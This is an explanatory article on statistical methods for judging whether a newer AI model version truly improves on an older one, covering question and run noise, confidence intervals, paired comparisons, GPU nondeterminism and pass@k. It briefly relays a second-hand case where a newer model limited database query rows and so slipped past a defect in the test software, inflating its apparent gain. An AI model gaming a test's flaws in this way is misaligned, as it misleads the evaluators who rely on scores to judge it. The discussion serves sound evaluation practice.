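# Statistics for measuring capability gains between AI model versions

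## What a measured gain between two model versions consists of

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. To compare a new version of a model with an old one, a tester gives both the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions in physics or chemistry, and others of long jobs such as repairing a fault in real software. Here, "question" means any single item on a benchmark, even one that takes hours. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right, and the gain is the newer version's score minus the older version's, in percentage points.

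A run is one attempt by a model at a question, though testers also call one pass through all of a benchmark's questions a run of the benchmark. The setup is everything around the model during the test: the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the computing budget, the settings that control how much chance affects its choice of words, the hardware, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model call tools and work through many steps.

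Other writers use different terms for these things. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "test items" for what engineers at the AI developer Anthropic call "tasks". The network consists of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Anthropic's engineers also call a single run a "trial". Evaluation practice is also unsettled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

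### The components of a measured gain

Suppose version 1 of a model scores 60 percent on a benchmark and version 2 scores 64 percent. It is natural to read the four points as improvement, but they are a sum:

measured gain = real gain under a stated setup + question noise + run noise + effect of setup differences + effect of faulty tasks or graders + effect of selective reporting

Every term can be negative, so a flat score can conceal an improvement just as a rising one can flatter.

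The real gain is the difference that would remain if both versions attempted the questions repeatedly under the same setup, with sound tasks and grading. The definition has to include the setup because a scaffold that suits version 2 may hamper version 1, in which case the size of the gain depends on which scaffold the tester picked.

Question noise arises because the benchmark could have contained different, equally good questions, and version 2 may happen to be strong on the ones it does contain. Run noise arises because a model's answer to the same question varies between attempts. Part of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in how models pick words. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as causes.

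Setups can easily differ when the two scores come from different reports. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing infrastructure alone can shift scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The questions can differ too. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing problems are 4.6 percent of the set, so a model's score on all 500 could fall anywhere in a range 4.6 percentage points wide, depending on how it would have done on them.

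Faults in the test can also contribute to a measured gain. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Graders can also reject good answers. Anthropic describes how its model Opus 4.5 failed a question because it found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A fault that affects both versions equally may leave the gain more or less intact, but a fault that affects only one is more likely to distort it. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* relays such a case from an Anthropic engineer. A newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which let it avoid a defect in the test software. Much of its apparent improvement disappeared once the engineer fixed the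 defect. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

Selection comes last, when someone decides which scores to publish. If a version's score has a standard deviation of three points from run to run, the best of five runs can be expected to land about three and a half points above the version's average. If a developer reports that best run for the new version and an ordinary run for the old one, selection accounts for most of a four-point gain.

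More data helps with only some of this.

| Component | More runs per question | More questions of the same kind | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question noise | No effect | Shrinks | Comparing the versions question by question |
| Run noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | For some multiple-choice tests, scoring the model's probability of the right answer |
| Setup differences | No effect | No effect | The same setup for both versions, or several setups for each |
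| Faulty tasks or graders | No effect | No effect | Checking tasks, grades and transcripts |
| Selective reporting | Helps in part, since less noise leaves less to select from | Helps in part | Fixing in advance what the report will contain |

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how little extra tasks improve a ranking when the error comes from the setup. They analysed 29,923 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of models that carry out tasks with tools, where the same model often appears under more than one scaffold. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web-browsing tasks, the reliability of the model ranking was 0.148, and infinitely many similar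 tasks would raise it only to 0.153. More tasks help so little because some of the error comes from how well each model fits its scaffold, and their formula divides that error by the number of scaffolds, not the number of tasks. Unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and the leaderboard compares models in general, not just successive versions of one.

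### Standard error, confidence interval, significance and power

For the two noises, statistics offers a standard toolkit, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out for language models. Its basic quantity is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to chance. Where every answer is simply right or wrong and the questions are independent of one another, the formula is

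standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

with p the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. Take a model that gets 120 of 200 questions right, a score of 60 percent. Then p(1 − p) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing by 200 gives 0.0012, and the square root of that is 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around the measured score. Averages over many independent questions closely follow a bell curve, on which 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The 95 percent interval here is therefore 60 ± 6.8, or about 53 to 67. The 95 percent refers to how often the method works. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of 200 questions and built an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value, but nobody can tell from the data whether this particular one does.

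Now bring in version 2, with 64 percent on 200 questions. Its standard error is about 3.4 points. If the two results are independent, the errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which comes to about 4.9 points for the gain. The four-point gain then has an interval from roughly −5.5 to +13.5. (A paired comparison, which works with the score differences on each question, usually narrows this a good deal.)

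Since that interval includes zero, the gain is not statistically significant. A difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level if two equally good versions would differ by at least that much less than 5 percent of the time by chance. The size of a difference does not by itself determine whether it is significant. In an example Miller invented, the model "Galleon" leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, and "Dreadnought" leads by 3.1 points on 164 programming problems. Galleon's lead has an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points, so it is significant. Dreadnought's lead is larger, but its interval runs from −1.0 to 7.2 points, so it may well be luck.

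A real gain can fail to reach statistical significance. How often this happens depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a gain of a given size when the gain is real. If version 2 really is four points better and the standard error is 4.9 points, a comparison of this kind would come out significant only about 13 percent of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a test therefore gives almost no information about whether the model improved.

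### Two readings of a score

All of this leaves open what the "true value" is, and there are two respectable answers.

A benchmark score can be read in two ways. On the fixed-benchmark reading, it describes how the model does on the benchmark's own questions only. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions the knowledge test for a driving licence, where the authorities publish the whole list of questions and a learner needs to be able to answer only those. On the wider-population reading, the questions are a sample from all questions of their kind, and the score estimates how the model would do on all of them. Similarly, a teacher sets ten algebra problems to find out how well a pupil does algebra in general, and another ten of equal difficulty would have served as well. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, February 2026) calls the two quantities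 benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, respectively.

The wider reading carries the larger uncertainty whenever questions differ in difficulty for the model. Miller's decomposition makes the reason plain. Each question has an average score, the one the model would reach on it over endless attempts. The variance of the benchmark score (the square of its standard error) is then

(variance of those averages across questions + average variance between runs of one question) / n

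The first term is question noise and the second is run noise. The fixed-benchmark reading drops the first, since no other questions could have come up. If the model with 120 right answers out of 200 always gets those 120 right and the other 80 wrong, its score on the fixed reading is 60 percent with no uncertainty. On the wider reading the standard error is still 3.5 points, because another 200 questions might have included 113 or 127 that the model can answer. If instead the model had a 60 percent chance on every question, all the noise would be run noise and the two readings would give the same standard error. Real benchmarks lie between these two cases. Miller works through a case where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, and a third of the variance is question noise. With 200 questions and one run each, the standard error in that case is about 2.9 points on the fixed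 reading and 3.5 on the wider one.

Two benchmarks with the same score can have different mixtures of questions that models answer consistently and questions they get right only some of the time. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83 percent both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and on "Formal Fallacies", where the model judges whether an argument is valid. The models' results on "Penguins in a Table" were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question but varied more between questions.

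The choice of reading can decide whether a gain counts as significant. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answers, one of them right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. The second is certainly better on those 100 questions, but its lead is very weak evidence about a wider population of questions, because the random choice of questions moves such a score by about five either way. Similarly, in NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed reading but not on the wider one. NIST also warns that the common formula, which produced the 3.5 points above, belongs to the wider reading and gives intervals that are too broad for a claim about only the questions at hand.

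Most claims about progress need the wider reading, because few people care about the particular questions in a benchmark. Wang gives an exception: if a model solved an important open problem in mathematics, nobody would object that the sample size was one. The wider reading also assumes that benchmark questions are drawn at random from an infinite pool, which they are not; Miller calls this population hypothetical and unseen. The interval accounts for the chance variation from choosing these questions rather than others built in the same way. No standard error can show whether such questions resemble the work people want done.

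### Safety thresholds and leaderboards

Some developers have committed to extra safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI's commitments are in its Preparedness Framework, and it says that capability measurements inform decisions under that policy. Suppose a developer sets a warning line at 65 percent on a 200-question test, and a new version scores 60. The confidence interval runs from 53 to 67, so the developer cannot rule out that the version has crossed the line. For this decision, the upper end of the interval matters more than the score. Requiring a significant result before believing in a gain would be unsafe here, because a small, noisy test would keep showing "no significant increase" however dangerous the model became.

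The parts of the error that do not shrink with more runs are harder to allow for. If a benchmark had as many broken tasks as OpenAI estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, about 30 percent, and those tasks rejected correct solutions, a perfect model would score about 70 percent however many times it was run. Poor elicitation (failing to find a setup in which the model shows what it can do) also lowers the score. Whether a model has passed a threshold depends on its absolute score, and Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined.

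A buyer might see a leaderboard where one model scores 72 percent and a cheaper one scores 70 on the same 500 questions. The standard error of each score is about two points. Wang's rule of thumb, which held for many benchmarks, is that the standard error of the difference between two models compared question by question is about the same as that of a single score. So the lead is about one standard error, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that wide roughly one time in three. A difference in infrastructure could also explain the gap.

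Which reliability figure is relevant also depends on how the buyer will use the model. A buyer who will use it in the scaffold that the leaderboard tested needs a ranking of model-scaffold combinations, and Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of such rankings between 0.935 and 0.994. A buyer who will put the model into their own software needs a ranking of the models alone, for which reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Both ranges describe whole rankings, in which the best entries are far better than the worst, but neighbouring models are harder to tell apart. When Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks to rank the models, the probability that the higher-ranked of two neighbours was the better model was close to 50% for many pairs.

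## Why the same model scores differently from run to run

The most familiar cause of run noise is the random selection of tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a language model writes. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities from the lengthened text. Once the draws differ between two attempts at the same question, the model is continuing two different texts.

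The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the likeliest tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest one, which engineers call greedy decoding. A tester can also fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. This makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't bring the score closer to the model's average, because the tester gets the same lucky or unlucky draws each time. Wang calls the method brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. Using the old version's seed to test a new version doesn't reproduce the old version's good or bad luck.

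### Why temperature 0 does not make results repeatable

The same prompt often produces different text from run to run, even with no random draws. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer starts with 0.1, adds 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it combines the two large numbers first. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

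Engineers disagree about what changes the order of addition from one request to the next. Graphics processors (GPUs) split work among many cores, and a common explanation is that the order depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. Thinking Machines Lab rejects it because multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave results identical to the last bit, and because a language model producing text usually performs no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

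The laboratory blames batching instead. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the user can't see or control. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet hours. Batching fits the matrix test better than finishing order does. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues are valid under either explanation, because they deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

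Tiny rounding differences change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs produced the same text up to a point. In one, the model then gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Such near-ties were frequent in models that reason at length before they answer, and a longer answer also has more places where a rounding difference can change a token.

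To measure the effect, the team ran four small open models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests, and repeated the runs in number formats of different precision. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. In FP32, a 32-bit format, it was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the BF16 standard deviation amounts to less than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, even though more than 90 percent of its answers differed at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Most of these differences must have left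 the grade unchanged or cancelled one another out.

One remedy is to calculate at higher numerical precision. Full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

Batch-invariant computation still involves rounding, but it performs each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. Programmers do this by rewriting the operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention). The result is somewhat slower, since the software can no longer rearrange the work to suit a small batch. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, the laboratory ran the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs with standard software. With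 batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 outputs were identical. A different GPU or software version can still change the result.

Repeatable results help anyone who wants to check a published score or find a bug, but they are less useful for judging a gain. A model's repeatable score still depends on how its near-ties happened to be resolved, and they will be resolved differently in a new version. Yuan and colleagues recommend that testers who can make several runs use random sampling and report error bars, and that those who can make only one greedy run use FP32.

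### Tools and environments

Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, also vary because their tools can return different results from one run to the next. A web search can bring up different pages on different days, and a slow command may finish in time in one attempt but not in the next. The model continues from text that includes these results, so any difference in them changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow.

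Testers can remove part of this variation by restoring the environment before each attempt. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 106 office tasks in 23 business web applications, locking the software versions and data and resetting every application to the same initial state. For the four models given repeated attempts, the best of three still averaged roughly 8 points above a single attempt, on a score that gives partial credit. The gap would have been zero if every attempt had gone the same way, but it isn't an error bar, because the best of three can never be lower than a typical single attempt. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining variation came from the models and how much from other sources, such as page timing. An AI grader that marked some of the work may also have added a little.

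### Sixty thousand attempts at one benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of run noise in agents. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each ask an agent to resolve a reported problem in real software, with automated tests to check whether it succeeded. The paper covers three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, the same model after further training on coding tasks; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model accessed through the servers of its developer, Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent, written by the same researchers, and a richer one called R2E-Gym, which was used to train DeepSWE-preview. Each pairing ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0, making 12 configurations. Each configuration ran on the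 whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

With no deliberate changes between the ten runs of a configuration, the best and worst scores still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, at its recommended temperature, scored from 28.8 to 32.4 percent, and Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure to apply to other cases. The table gives each configuration's average score in percent, followed by ± and the standard deviation of its ten scores in points.

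| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

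The median standard deviation is 1.5 points. If two versions are equally good on these tasks and a tester runs each once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, and a gap of two points or more occurs about one time in three. Developers announce gains of two or three points, and Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that such a gain may be only noise when it comes from single runs. They tested only one benchmark, and a model that solves nearly every task every time would vary less than these three did.

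The team also found that two attempts at the same task typically first differ within the first 1 percent of the text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, it moved from token 9 to token 32. Temperature 0 therefore delays the first difference by a few dozen tokens in records that are thousands of tokens long.

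In one example, Qwen3-32B made two attempts at temperature 0 to add a feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The feature would let programmers loop directly over the pages of Django's `Paginator` class. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical in both attempts. At token 94, one attempt went on to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". In their first tool calls, one attempt searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, and the other searched a whole directory. The attempt with the narrow search found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The attempt with the wide search examined more of the code and solved the task.

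Bjarnason and colleagues call this a butterfly effect and expect it to be worse on longer tasks. One pair of attempts isn't enough to prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, since either attempt could have gone right or wrong at many later points. The team also didn't measure how run noise grows with task length, so their expectation about longer tasks remains a reasonable conjecture.

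### At least one success, or success every time

Because results vary between attempts, "the score" can mean different things. The usual score, pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the questions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

Testers estimate both from the same data. If a model makes m attempts at each question and c of them succeed, then

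pass@k = average over questions of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over questions of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Take a question with three successes in ten attempts, and let k be 5. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The question therefore contributes 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, to pass@5. It contributes nothing to pass^5, because no five attempts can all succeed when only three did.

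DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average single try (pass@1), 52.9 percent at least once in five tries (pass@5) and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent. The largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5 among the 12 configurations was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

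A new version can gain on one of these measures and lose on another. Wang imagines an old version with a 10 percent chance of solving each question and a new version that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10 to 50 percent, and pass^5 rises from almost zero to 50 percent. But with fifty attempts per question, the old version would solve 99.5 percent of the questions at least once, while the new one would still solve 50 percent. Someone who can check answers reliably and retry easily would be better off with the old version. Wang thinks the later stages of training can cause this kind of trade-off, raising average accuracy while making the answers less varied.

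In another of Wang's examples, one version has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and the other has a 90 percent chance. If users ask each question many times and take the most common answer, the gain disappears because both versions reach 100 percent.

Pass@k suits work that can be checked automatically, such as code with a good set of tests. It also suits estimates of what a persistent attacker could get out of a model. Pass^k matters more to a company that wants an agent to handle refunds unattended.

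### Estimating run noise from question-level results

The natural way to measure run noise is to run the whole benchmark a few times and take the standard deviation of the scores. Wang shows that this wastes most of the data. Every question that a model has attempted more than once carries its own evidence of how much the answers vary, and averaging each run into one number throws that evidence away. The better estimate works question by question:

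run noise of a single-run score = √( average over questions of [m/(m − 1) × p(1 − p)] / n )

Here m is the number of attempts at each question, p the share of them that succeeded, and n the number of questions. A few attempts understate the true variation, and the factor m/(m − 1) corrects for this. Averaging m runs divides the result by a further √m.

Two runs are enough to use the formula. Suppose version 1 averages 60 percent over two runs of a 200-question benchmark, and the runs disagree on 60 of the questions. The term in square brackets is zero for each question where the runs agree, because p is 0 or 1, and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for each question where they disagree, because p is one half. Its average over all the questions is 0.5 × 60/200 = 0.15. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.027, or 2.7 points of run noise. Subtracting the square of this from the square of the total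 standard error, 3.5 points, and taking the square root leaves 2.1 points of question noise.

Wang compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a coin toss for every answer. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but the estimate from the five whole-benchmark scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate. With a true run noise of 5 points, the estimate from five scores will usually fall between 1.7 and 8.3 points, which is close to useless, while the question-level estimate will usually fall between about 4.8 and 5.2. Five scores provide only four independent comparisons, whereas 100 questions with five attempts each provide 400.

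The formula assumes that chance affects each question independently. This holds for random token sampling. It would fail if, for instance, an overloaded server cut off dozens of attempts in the same run, because scores would then vary more between runs than the formula predicts. It also fails for differences between models trained from different random starting points, because those differences affect many questions at once.

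Each standard deviation in the table of SWE-bench Verified results is calculated from the whole-benchmark scores of ten runs. With so few runs, it is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so part of the difference between the lowest (0.7) and the highest (1.8) is probably due to chance.

### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Miller advises against turning down the temperature to reduce run-to-run noise from random draws, unless the tester wants to study the model at the new temperature. He gives two examples of what can go wrong.

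In his case of evenly spread difficulty, now with true-or-false questions, the model's probability of answering correctly at temperature 1 runs evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance between attempts at one question is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer it assigns the higher probability, so it is right every time on half of the questions and wrong every time on the other half. The variance between attempts drops to zero, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, which equals the old total. If the questions are treated as a sample from a wider population, the standard error with one attempt per question is therefore the same at both temperatures. With many attempts per question, it is larger at temperature 0, because repeated attempts average away only the variance between attempts.

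Now suppose the model's probabilities of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Its average score at temperature 1 is 2/3. At temperature 0, it correctly answers every question on which that probability was above 1/2 and misses the rest, so its score rises to 3/4. Lowering the temperature has changed the score even though the model is the same, and has increased the variance between questions about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

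Measurements confirm that lowering the temperature trades run noise for question noise. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about understanding and predicting what short programs do, Wang found that run noise dominated comparisons between models at temperature 0.8 and question noise dominated at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same. The objection is weaker if the benchmark's questions are treated as fixed, because question noise is then left out. The shift in the average score is a problem in either case.

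With agents, setting the temperature to 0 may not reduce run-to-run noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it raised the standard deviation in four of six pairings of model and scaffold and lowered it in none. Each increase could be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that temperature 0 reduces the noise.

When the models always had to take the likeliest token, DeepSWE-preview's average score dropped from 31.4 to 20.4 percent in nano-agent and from 34.4 to 19.2 percent in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. Bjarnason and colleagues take the drop as evidence that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. The model may also get stuck repeating itself without randomness, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

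Temperature changes the measured gain between two versions of a model. DeepSWE-preview, for example, is a further-trained version of Qwen3-32B. In R2E-Gym, it scores 10.5 points higher than Qwen3-32B at the recommended temperatures but 3.1 points lower at temperature 0. That 3.1-point difference is about four times the standard error that run noise gives to a difference between two ten-run averages. A tester who set both models to temperature 0 for a cleaner comparison would have reported that the extra training made the model worse.

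## Uncertainty from the choice of questions, and comparing versions question by question

How much repeated runs can help depends on how a score's variance splits into question noise and run noise. Miller derives the split by writing a model's score on question i as a sum:

score on question i = xᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's average score on the question over infinitely many attempts, and eᵢ is the run noise in a single attempt. If a model solves a question 70% of the time, xᵢ is 0.7, and eᵢ is +0.3 when the model succeeds and −0.7 when it fails.

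Suppose the model makes m attempts at each of n questions and the tester averages them. More attempts leave xᵢ as it was but average out eᵢ, so

variance of the benchmark score = (Q + R/m) / n

where Q is the variance of xᵢ across questions and R is the average variance between attempts at one question. Q produces question noise and R produces run noise.

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example, in which two versions of a model answer the same 200 questions.

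| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 65% |
| Variance between questions (Q) | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Variance between attempts at one question (R) | 0.09 | 0.0875 |
| Total (Q + R) | 0.24 | 0.2275 |

The totals equal p(1 − p) because every answer is either right or wrong. With one run, version 1's standard error is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 percentage points. Five runs reduce it to 2.9 points, but no number of runs can reduce it below 2.7, because repeating the test doesn't change Q/n. More runs can therefore narrow version 1's confidence interval by at most 21 percent.

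The limit depends on how R compares with Q. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, which makes R twice Q. Compared with a single run, two runs then reduce the variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises repeating runs until R/m is small next to Q, since further runs achieve little after that.

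On some multiple-choice tests, if the model answers without writing out any reasoning, the tester can use the probability it gives to the correct option as its score. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7, which is xᵢ, so there is no run noise and no need to repeat the question. This doesn't work for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

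### Related questions and repeated answers

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but on many benchmarks they aren't. A reading-comprehension test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Suppose the 200 questions covered 40 passages, with five questions on each. In the extreme case where version 1 always gets all five right or all five wrong, the benchmark gives only 40 independent results, and the standard error of version 1's 60 percent score rises from 3.5 to 7.7 points.

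Real benchmarks fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Clustered standard errors, a method Miller takes from the social sciences, measure where. A cluster is a group of related questions, and the formula adds a term for the pairs of questions inside each one:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. Here sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score over the whole benchmark. Each product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, and the ordinary standard error is about right.

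Miller calculated both the ordinary and the clustered standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, or 3.05 times as large. Miller lists 9,622 questions about 588 passages for DROP. Variance is the square of the standard error, so clustering raised it about ninefold, and the benchmark was only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Testers therefore have to calculate the correction separately for each benchmark.

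Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustering questions by the unit of randomisation. If a benchmark's makers picked passages and then wrote several questions about each, the questions about each passage form a cluster.

Repeated runs also create clusters, because an easy question tends to stay easy in every run, so the answers to it are closely related. Five runs of the 200-question benchmark give 1,000 answers from version 1, and the correct standard error for the wider population of questions is 2.9 points. Treating the answers as independent and using n = 1,000 in the basic formula gives 1.5 points, just over half the correct figure. If the benchmark is treated as fixed, only run noise matters and the standard error is √(0.09/1,000), or 0.9 points. The pooled figure of 1.5 points is then too large, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty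 between questions as random noise.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found errors of about this size in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. Their main figures come from 14 of the models, because the other two had settings that were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control. The interval from pooled answers was typically 2.05 times too narrow for a claim about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for a claim about these 99. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95 percent intervals contained the wider-population value only 60 to 72 percent of the time.

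The tester can avoid the mistake by averaging the five answers to each question and then calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

### Subtracting scores question by question

When two versions answer the same questions, the tester can make a paired comparison by subtracting version 1's score from version 2's on each question and working only with the differences. This is better than calculating a standard error for each version and combining the two, because it takes into account that both versions faced the same questions. Similarly, a ten-point gap between two pupils' exam scores is stronger evidence if both sat the same exam, because neither could have had an easier one.

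The variance of a difference follows from the school formula (b − a)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Let a and b be how far the two versions' scores on a question lie from their own averages. Averaging both sides over all questions gives

variance of the difference = variance of version 1's scores + variance of version 2's scores − 2 × covariance

The covariance is the average of the products ab. It is positive if the two versions tend to do well on the same questions. An unpaired comparison leaves it out, as if each version had answered a separate set of questions.

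Run noise contributes nothing to the covariance, because version 1's luck on a question has no connection with version 2's. Only the lasting success rates contribute. With subscripts for the versions and C for the covariance of their success rates, the full formula is

variance of the gain = [Q₁ + Q₂ − 2C + (R₁ + R₂)/m] / n

Suppose the two versions' success rates on individual questions correlate at 0.9, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. Then C is 0.9 × √(0.15 × 0.14), or 0.130. The question part of the variance falls from 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.29 to 0.29 − 0.261 = 0.029, a tenth of what it was. The run part stays at 0.1775 for a single run. Dividing by 200 and taking square roots gives the standard error of the 5-point gain, in percentage points:

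| | One run each | Five runs each | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Paired | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Fixed-benchmark reading | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

The unpaired comparison with one run gives an interval from −4.5 to +14.5 points, which is too wide to show which version is better. Pairing alone narrows it to −1.3 to +11.3, but the gain is still not significant. If the measured gain stays at 5 points over five runs, the paired interval is 1.5 to 8.5, and a tester can conclude that version 2 is better on questions of this kind. For a claim about only these 200 questions, the interval is 2.4 to 7.6.

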